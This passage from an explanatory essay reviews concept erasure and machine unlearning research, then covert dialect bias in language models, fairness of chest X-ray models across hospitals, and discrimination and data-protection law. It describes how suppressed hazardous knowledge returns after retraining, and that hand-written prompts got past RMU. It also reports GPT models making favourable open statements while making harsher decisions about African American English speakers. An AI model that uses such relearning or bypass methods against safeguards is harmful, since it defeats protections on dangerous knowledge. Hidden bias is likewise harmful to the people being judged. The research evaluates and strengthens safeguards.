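| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 |

Linear erasure consistently slowed learning across architectures and datasets, though for ConvNeXt in this table the difference is within the margin of error. It slowed learning in wider networks too. But the networks still learned. The MLP's description length rose by only 19%, so it evidently found other patterns that distinguished the classes.

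Quadratic erasure slowed the two simple networks much more. But with ConvNeXt, the description length fell to a third of its original value. The network at first learned more slowly than with any other eraser, but after about 16 passes through the data its loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Swin showed the same late drop, but its slow start kept the description length above normal. MLPs with two or three layers also backfired on another dataset, so the problem is not confined to modern designs.

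The eraser itself had added the extra information. LEACE applies one formula to every image, so by the data processing inequality its output cannot contain more information about the class than the image did. QLEACE applies a different formula to each class, so its output depends on the label as well as the image and can contain more information about the class than the image did.

An invented example with one pixel shows how QLEACE can leak information about the class into the data. Suppose brightness ranges from 0 to 1 in two equally common classes and averages 0.5 in both, but its standard deviation is 0.2 in the first class and 0.3 in the second. QLEACE gives both classes a standard deviation of 0.25 by multiplying each deviation from the average by 1.25 in the first class and by 0.83 in the second. A white pixel, with a brightness of 1, becomes 1.125 in the first class and 0.917 in the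 second. The means and variances now match, but any value above 0.917 must come from the first class. A flexible network can learn this rule, which did not exist before the edit.

An eraser like this is also awkward to use because it needs the label of every new input. To edit a new biography, a developer would have to know the person's gender.

Quirke and Belrose therefore tried a label-free version, which applies LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the classes' variances differ most. The deletion is similar to the variance step that Avitan and colleagues used. This version cannot inject information, but it leaves some quadratic information behind. In most of their experiments, it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. They suspected that deleting those directions partly normalised the data and so made learning easier, but their test was inconclusive. They recommend LEACE as reliable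 for making a feature harder to learn and advise caution with the quadratic methods.

### A class that disappears only from the output

Unlearning starts with a network that already has the unwanted knowledge. The usual sign of success is that the network stops giving the answer, but this is easy to achieve without removing much of that knowledge.

Unlearning that changes only an image classifier's readout can lower the score for "airplane" so far that the network never predicts it, giving zero accuracy on that class. Because a readout edit doesn't change the representation, pictures of airplanes can still form their own cluster there, and a new readout would recognise them.

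Even a perfect match with the outputs of a model that never saw an airplane would not rule this out. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove this in *Erased, but Not Gone* with a short construction. Let *W* be the readout's weights and *z* a nonzero vector with *Wz* = 0. Suppose we take the model that never saw an airplane and add *z* to its representation *x* of every airplane picture. The outputs don't change, because *W*(*x* + *z*) = *Wx*, but a probe that measures along *z* detects the shift.

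To see whether real unlearning methods leave such traces, Yong and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and applied seven methods to make it forget airplanes. For comparison, they trained other models without any airplane pictures. They then froze each model's representation and trained a new linear readout on all ten classes, including airplanes. The last column of the table shows how closely each model's pattern of similarities among airplane pictures matches the pattern in the models trained without airplanes, where 1 is a perfect match.

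| Model | Accuracy, airplanes | Accuracy, other classes | Linear probe, airplanes | Similarity to retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.58 |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0.0% | 98.7% | 45.1% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 99.0% | 46.0% | 0.52 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 49.4% | 0.44 |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 27.6% | 54.2% | 0.02 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 97.9% | 74.7% | 0.09 |
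| SSD | 0.0% | 97.4% | 70.2% | 0.60 |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 98.4% | 83.4% | 0.63 |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 96.9% | 70.2% | 0.63 |

The right baseline for the probe is 45.1%, not zero or the 10% that guessing would give, because a network that has learned to recognise birds and ships presumably has features that also help describe airplanes. Four methods left the probe far above this baseline, at 70% to 83%, although the models almost never recognised an airplane. Boundary Shrink and UNSIR came closer to it, but they also damaged recognition of the other classes.

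SCRUB is the hardest case to judge. It matched the retrained model on the probe and on both accuracies, yet its representations of airplanes were less similar to the retrained models' than the original model's were. Some difference is normal, because models trained without airplanes also differ from each other. Yong and colleagues trained ten such models, whose similarity to one another was mostly between 0.78 and 0.84. All seven unlearned models fell below that range.

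However, a model can differ from a retrained one in ways that never matter, so these differences don't by themselves show that the class is easier to bring back.

### Relearning and its control

A relearning test briefly retrains the unlearned model and measures how quickly the ability returns. The retraining may simply teach the ability again, so the test needs a control model that never had the knowledge and gets the same retraining. If the unlearned model gains the ability faster than the control, it probably still had some of the knowledge.

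Yong and colleagues retrained some of their models on five airplane pictures and counted how many passes through the data it took before each model recognised 90% of the airplanes in a test set.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without airplanes | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
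| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than the control and kept more of their other abilities, which is good evidence that they had retained something about airplanes. SCRUB's result, which looks the worst, is weaker evidence because its accuracy on the other classes was zero. It had presumably started to label every picture an airplane, which takes no knowledge of airplanes. Amnesiac never recovered, although the probe had recognised 74.7% of the airplanes from its representation. So information that is easy to find with a probe does not always return quickly in retraining, at least with five pictures and three runs.

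### Facts that come back together

Most relearning tests on language models have lacked a control model trained without the knowledge in question, because training a large model a second time is usually too expensive. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that doesn't need one.

They began by defining removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *θ* be the trained model's weights and *U* the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if:

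*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger test for it indirectly:

1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
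4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining never includes the facts in the test. If the model now answers them correctly more often than chance, the answers must have survived the unlearning. The score is:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and three unlearning methods. One raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts, one (RMU) disrupts its internal representations of the unwanted topics, and one trains it on wrong answers. For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. When they made RMU so strong that accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

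The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much capability returns, because some guesses are correct. On questions with four options, if the original model answers 60% correctly, a model that guesses at random still has a recovery rate of about 42%. But 88% is well above the rate from guessing unless the original model was also close to guessing.

The result was different for invented birthdays of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model first. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, so those models answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods may have removed nearly everything the model had learned about them. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts taught in a short extra round of training are more superficial and easier to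 undo. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the original training.

They also checked that the test can detect hidden facts in a model that certainly has some. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. The first half still contained the birthdays, but accuracy on the unlearned ones fell to 35%. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

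A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal, however. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent pieces.

### Why the behaviour goes first

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, offer an explanation for why so much survives, based on how training moves the weights. They trained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, then continued training on sequences that used only half of the rules. This second stage did not explicitly penalise the omitted rules.

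The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules. But when those rules appeared in the input, the networks still interpreted them correctly and used them to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

The training algorithm, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate *η* at every step. If successive steps push a weight in the same direction, it travels a distance of about *ηt* in *t* steps. If the directions are random, the distance grows only as *η*√*t*. To travel a distance *d* therefore takes:

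- about *d* ÷ *η* steps under a steady push
- about (*d* ÷ *η*)² steps under random drift

Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that the time to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time to lose the representation was inversely proportional to its square. If the learning rate is three times lower, suppression takes three times as long and the loss of the representation nine times as long. This fits their explanation that training pushes steadily against producing the deleted rules but not against understanding them, so the understanding wears away only through accumulated noise. A penalty that kept the weights near their original values could preserve it indefinitely without delaying the suppression.

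They also compared relearning with a control, the same network trained from random weights. When they resumed training on the full grammar soon after the suppression, the rules at the upper three of the four levels returned faster than the control learned them. When they waited until the representations had decayed, only the top level's rules returned faster. The bottom level's rules always returned more slowly than the control learned them, even while the network's representation of them was intact. The control learned those simple rules within a few steps, whereas the suppressed network first had to undo the suppression. Slower relearning than the control therefore does not prove that the knowledge has gone, although this experiment was a single run.

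A similar pattern appeared in natural language. A small model trained on English and French stopped writing French within 100 steps of English-only training, but exposure to French at that stage restored this ability immediately. After longer English-only training, the model's representation of French deteriorated and relearning became much harder.

### Retraining on harmless data

Retraining can restore forgotten answers without including the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that the form of the new sentences can matter more than their topic. Text about other people in the same format restored the forgotten answers, but text about the same people in a different format did not. This might partly explain the high recovery rates that Deeb and Roger found, since their retraining and test questions had the same format.

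*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) extends the problem to models that represent a database of facts as vectors. The researchers retrain the unlearned model on an update that contains no forgotten fact, and give the same update to a model trained without those facts. Comparing the two separates what the update revives from what any model would infer from it. In image generators, too, further training on unrelated concepts can make an erased one reappear. Developers of newer erasure methods now test them against deliberate attempts at recovery, as Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues do in *BARRIER* (2026).

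Some recent unlearning methods for language models resist relearning better than older ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods and tests it with Deeb and Roger's procedure. The researchers compared versions with and without the addition that had forgotten equally well before retraining, because a model that has forgotten more has more room to recover. Retraining brought back less of the forgotten material in the versions with the addition. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that also slows relearning compared with several older methods, but a model retrained without the data resists relearning better.

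A high score before retraining does not guarantee that a method will resist it. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, but its performance deteriorated after one pass of training on the forgotten material. That training included the forgotten facts themselves, so some of the recovery would probably also have occurred in a model that had never been trained on them.

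### Distilling into a fresh network

All these methods start from a network that has the knowledge and adjust its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that this starting point is a problem. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, planning to remove the Korean. They also trained a model of the same design on only the English text, as an ideal. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the ideal model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

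Matching the ideal model's outputs is the best result an unlearning method can achieve if it judges success by outputs. Yet when Lee and colleagues retrained the bilingual model and the ideal model on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a randomly initialized network to reproduce the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model. Since this network and the bilingual model had the same outputs, the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights. An experiment on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

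In practice a developer has no ideal model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the original model and trained a fresh network to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The fresh network learns the unlearned model's behavior without inheriting the suppressed ability in its weights. The fresh network resisted relearning far better than the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained without the unwanted data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning had worked badly. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted skills, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method.

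Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one only partly:

new starting weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *αβ* × random noise

With *α* = 0 the old weights don't change, and with *α* = *β* = 1 the network starts afresh. In between, a larger *α* gives more resistance to relearning but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest, this approach matched the resistance of a model trained only on wanted data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

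The results were weaker for an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, on a benchmark of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The treated model resisted relearning better, but its MMLU score fell by almost five percentage points, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model with too little text, equal to 0.015% of its original training data. That is plausible, but they didn't try more.

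### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

The most thorough option is to filter the training data, so that the model never learns the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter language models, targeting biological knowledge that might help someone cause harm. Their benchmark measures that knowledge indirectly, using less dangerous questions.

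O'Brien and colleagues searched the training data for documents that contained at least two terms from an automatically compiled list. The stricter version of their filter discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, a text classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage of training, so that harmless ones could stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models had far less knowledge of the unwanted topics than an unfiltered one, and the researchers saw no loss of general knowledge.

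Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice benchmark, where chance is 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a stricter format in which the model never sees the options together. In the stricter format, the filtered models scored at about chance.

Filtering withstood retraining much better than methods applied after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on relevant scientific text, about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the unwanted topics, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of unwanted text.

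O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not much for a determined attacker, but they expect the data to be the main obstacle. Assembling the benchmark and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to obtain. A model needs such material to learn a subject from the beginning, but may not need it to recover a subject it has only suppressed.

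A filtered model can still use the relevant information if it appears in the input, for example through a web search. Circuit breaking helped with this, and the two safeguards worked better together, but no combination withstood every test. Filtering also seems unsuited to tendencies such as writing toxic text, since models trained on data filtered for toxicity do not consistently resist retraining better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency doesn't depend on such knowledge and can emerge without those documents. Gender would be even harder to filter out, because almost any text about people contains information about it.

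### When suppression is enough

Suppressing knowledge through ordinary unlearning costs far less than filtering or distillation, and there is a strong argument that it is sometimes good enough when the law doesn't require data to be erased. People who use a model through a website cannot retrain it, so they cannot recover knowledge that only retraining would bring back. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require information to be hard enough to access, and Yong and colleagues consider output tests useful for models that people can use only by sending text and reading replies.

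The argument works for hosted models whose provider keeps the weights private. Such a provider can also monitor requests, block some replies and correct mistakes later. Because a filtered model can still use information in its input, the provider can even give trusted users access to a specialist database and withhold it from everyone else. But the suppression still has to withstand clever prompts, which is hard to establish because no test can cover every prompt. RMU, for instance, resisted many automated attacks before people got past it with hand-written ones.

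The argument fails for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Protection then depends on how much training it takes to restore the capability, and it takes little if the knowledge is still in the weights.

Suppression can also fail for hosted models, because many are trained further after the unlearning, either by the provider or by customers adapting them to their own data. As the experiment with encyclopedia articles illustrates, this training can bring the knowledge back even when nobody intends harm, and neither the provider nor the customer may notice. On a smaller scale, much of the gap between women and men came back when researchers refitted the profession classifier after LEACE. A provider that relies on suppression would therefore have to repeat its tests after every update, even those unrelated to the suppressed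 knowledge.

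## What claims of removal need to show

People who audit a deployed system usually can't retrain it or inspect its representations. They can only vary the input and compare the outputs, so they may miss a bias if they change the wrong part of the input.

### Open statements and hidden cues

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant". They then tested the models without mentioning race, by putting 2,019 tweets in African American English, and a standard American English translation of each, into prompts like "a person who says … tends to be". The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect in this test were all negative.

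African American English also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. Experiments with Appalachian English and garbled text indicated that a general penalty for nonstandard language could not explain the stereotypes.

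Training on human feedback, which steers a model towards answers that people rate highly, seems to have improved only the open statements. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the openly stated adjectives rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For the adjectives associated with the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be chance. The two models may differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of human feedback. But an audit based only on direct questions would have shown a large improvement.

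These models are several generations old, and the figures may not hold for current ones. Even the direction of the bias may have changed, since the racial gaps in the 2025 hiring experiments with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates. But those experiments signalled race to the commercial models mainly through names, and a model may respond differently to a dialect.

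### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

A medical model can also pass an audit at one hospital and fail at the next. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They varied the diagnosis, the training method and its settings. They focused mainly on underdiagnosis, in which a model misses disease in a sick patient.

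Researchers in Boston froze each network's representation and trained a linear probe on it to predict age, race or sex. Networks that encoded these attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps in underdiagnosis between groups. For age and the label "No Finding", which marks a healthy X-ray, the correlation was 0.82. Several methods for reducing bias closed such gaps with little loss of accuracy.

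Accuracy in Boston was a good guide to accuracy elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was not a good guide to fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute. In five of them, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on outside images, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. They also describe a model trained in California that had almost no gap between the sexes there, but on the Boston images wrongly called sick women healthy 3.2 percentage points more often than sick men.

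A hospital that buys a model may have no labelled images of its own to test it on. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules for choosing a network using only the Boston data, and tested the chosen networks in 42 outside settings. Choosing the network whose representation revealed least about demographics led to smaller gaps in those settings, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, an adversarial one that removes demographic information did best. The link between age and disease probably differs from hospital to hospital, so a network that relies less on age is less affected by the change.

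Less encoding goes with fairer results at new hospitals, but only on average. The networks being compared were trained in different ways, and whatever reduced the encoding may also have helped them generalise. Yang and colleagues also point out that some demographic attributes are real causes of disease, as sex is for breast cancer, and that a model should not ignore those. In the fairer networks, however, the predicted risks for "No Finding" tended to differ more in reliability between groups.

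A more direct test is to edit only the representation. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the representations that existing image models computed for chest X-rays. They then trained new classifiers on the edited representations, and age-related gaps in underdiagnosis shrank. This is stronger evidence that the encoding contributed to the gaps than a correlation would be. However, they trained and tested on patients from the same dataset, and fitted LEACE on the test patients too, which a hospital could not do for patients it has yet to see.

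Askari and Golnari found that the same edit, erasing demographics, did not improve privacy. Their membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, was as successful as before. The type of classifier mattered far more. With one image model, the attack had a 0.907 chance of ranking a true member above a non-member when the classifier was a small neural network and a 0.694 chance when it was linear, although both classifiers diagnosed about equally well. A developer therefore can't cite the erasure of race from a model as evidence that the model protects its patients' records.

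### Discrimination law

A developer who can show that a readout ignores gender has a defence against the charge of treating people differently because of their gender, but some laws also cover unequal results. According to the National Law Review, disparate impact occurs when a neutrally worded policy or practice affects people disproportionately depending on a protected characteristic, even with no apparent intent to discriminate. A model that gives no weight to gender but a large weight to "husband" could fit this description. EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, which covers apparently neutral criteria that put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criteria are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

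Such claims often start from the rate at which a system selects each group, which the TPR gap doesn't measure. Suppose again that 10% of the men and 2% of the women in a dataset are surgeons, and a classifier recognises 70% of the surgeons of each gender and labels no one else a surgeon. Its TPR gap is zero, yet it selects 7% of the men and 1.4% of the women. An employer might be able to justify that difference by the requirements of the job.

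The US federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact. McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025) traces the change to Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which seeks to end such liability wherever possible. Dorsey & Whitney's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, told its investigators to close all pending disparate impact charges. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

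Other agencies followed in 2026:

- **Lending:** The consumer finance regulator issued a rule in April that ends its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).
- **Transport:** The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) eliminated disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules in June.
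- **Health care:** The health department did the same in July, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports. This affects hospitals that receive federal money and might use models like the X-ray classifiers.

The Justice Department has gone further. In a legal opinion described in HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), the department considers liability for disparate impact alone unconstitutional and the EEOC's guidelines on it unlawful, though it accepts that unequal results may help identify intentional discrimination.

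None of this repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991, and workers can sue under it. A former EEOC administrative judge told HR Dive that the executive order violated federal law. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, so when an agency drops those regulations, nobody else can enforce them. An American employer therefore still has reason to measure its hiring model's results, while a hospital faces less federal pressure to measure the results of its own models.

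The Justice Department also objects that disparate-impact rules push employers to take race into account. This objection could affect which eraser an employer should choose. LEACE edits everyone's data in the same way. QLEACE uses a formula that depends on the group, so an employer using it would process applicants differently by race or gender, which seems much harder to defend.

### Data for finding bias

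A developer can't measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to which group. EU law treats data about race, health and sexual orientation as "special categories" that organisations may process only in limited circumstances. Gender is not one of these categories, so an audit for gender bias faces fewer legal restrictions than one for racial bias.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting harmful bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, added Article 4a to the Act, which lets these providers process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but states that it does not oblige this second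 group to look for bias.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the amendment in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for weakening or complicating the safeguards on sensitive data. It also notes that key duties now start only in December 2027 for many high-risk systems and in August 2028 for others.

Two of the conditions in Article 4a directly affect concept removal. The first is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. Karvonen and Marks found their racial directions using synthetic descriptions of people, so a developer who can do the same may struggle to justify fitting an eraser on real racial data. Testing the finished system on real applicants would be easier to justify.

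The second condition is that the developer deletes the sensitive data once the bias has been corrected, or earlier if the data's retention period ends. But refitting a readout can bring bias back, and a developer who has deleted the data can't check for it. Perhaps regulators will accept that bias in a regularly retrained system is never finally corrected. Otherwise, the developer would have to collect the data again for each test.

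### Erasing personal data

Data-protection law can require a different kind of removal, the erasure of personal data. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to this, with exceptions. How far the right applies to a model trained on the data is still under debate.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, takes the view in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data from the model itself or obtain it, even by accident, through queries. It says regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else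 is reasonably likely to use, and take direct access to the model into account.

An output filter can help with queries but doesn't prevent extraction from the weights, so a filter alone shouldn't be enough to make a model anonymous. The EDPB still accepts filters, along with techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training, as measures that reduce the harm to individuals. These measures can help a developer justify processing the data. If the developer processed the data unlawfully, a regulator may order it to delete part of the dataset, or the whole dataset or the model if partial deletion is impossible and the order would be proportionate. The regulator may consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

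*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues that developers and policymakers often confuse removing data with suppressing outputs. Suppression leaves the data's influence in the weights, so it would probably not satisfy a law that demands removal. Retraining without the data removes that influence, but the new model may still produce the unwanted output. The paper gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

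The same thing can happen with private facts. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records. If a user supplies the patient's age and address, the model may still correctly infer an illness from the records of similar people. Retraining resolves the patient's complaint if they objected to their records being used without consent, but not if they wanted to keep the illness secret.

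The kind of removal a developer needs depends on the purpose. In a 2019 case about search results, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to stop showing certain links to users in the EU but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data, so suppression was enough. Suppressing a concept can even conflict with deleting it, since a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise Spiderman.

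One objection is that developers can often manage without the guarantees this argument focuses on. Filtering out biological texts worked well, and suppression may be enough for some hosted models. The argument is stronger for "Spiderman", because a developer would have to decide whether to delete every photograph of a Halloween costume.

### Matching claims to tests

The table pairs four common claims with the evidence that would support them.

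| Claim | Test | Control | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| This readout ignores the concept | Change the concept's score and check that no output changes, through any path | Make the same change in the unedited model, where outputs should move | "The model doesn't use gender", though other scores or proxies may carry it |
| No linear probe finds it | Freeze the edited representation and train new linear probes on it | The majority baseline, and how well the task label alone predicts the concept | "The concept is gone", though a nonlinear probe may find it |
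| Decisions do not differ by group | Compare selection and error rates on real cases, and swap cues such as names and dialect, after any refitting and at each new site | The unedited model on the same cases, and a largest acceptable gap fixed in advance | "The model is fair", from one measure, one site or one kind of cue |
| The ability cannot be cheaply restored | Retrain on related and on harmless data, and record the cost of recovery | The same retraining on a model that never had the ability | "The knowledge is erased", because the model no longer gives the answer |

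The decision test comes closest to measuring what an applicant or patient cares about, but a developer can pass it by testing too few people. With a small sample, even a large gap may not be statistically significant, and the developer may wrongly report this as "no difference".

Askari and Golnari avoided this mistake by using an equivalence test, which requires evidence that an effect is small. They tested whether patients whose demographics a model encoded strongly were easier to identify as members of the training data. They counted a correlation as equivalent to zero only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 0.1 of zero, and they set a similar limit on how much the encoding could improve predictions of who was vulnerable. All 72 relationships they tested on one dataset met both conditions.

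The same approach works for a TPR gap. Suppose a developer decides beforehand that a gap of up to 0.05 is acceptable, and the classifier recognises about 70% of surgeons. With *n* women and *n* men, the 95% interval around the measured gap is roughly:

gap ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ *n*)

If the measured gap is 0.02 and there are 100 surgeons of each gender, the confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.15. The difference isn't significant, but the true gap could be three times the limit of 0.05. With 2,000 surgeons of each gender, the interval runs from −0.01 to just under 0.05, and the developer can claim that the gap is within the limit. Bias in Bios, though large, contains only 1,406 rappers in total, so it has too few people in some professions to support such a claim.
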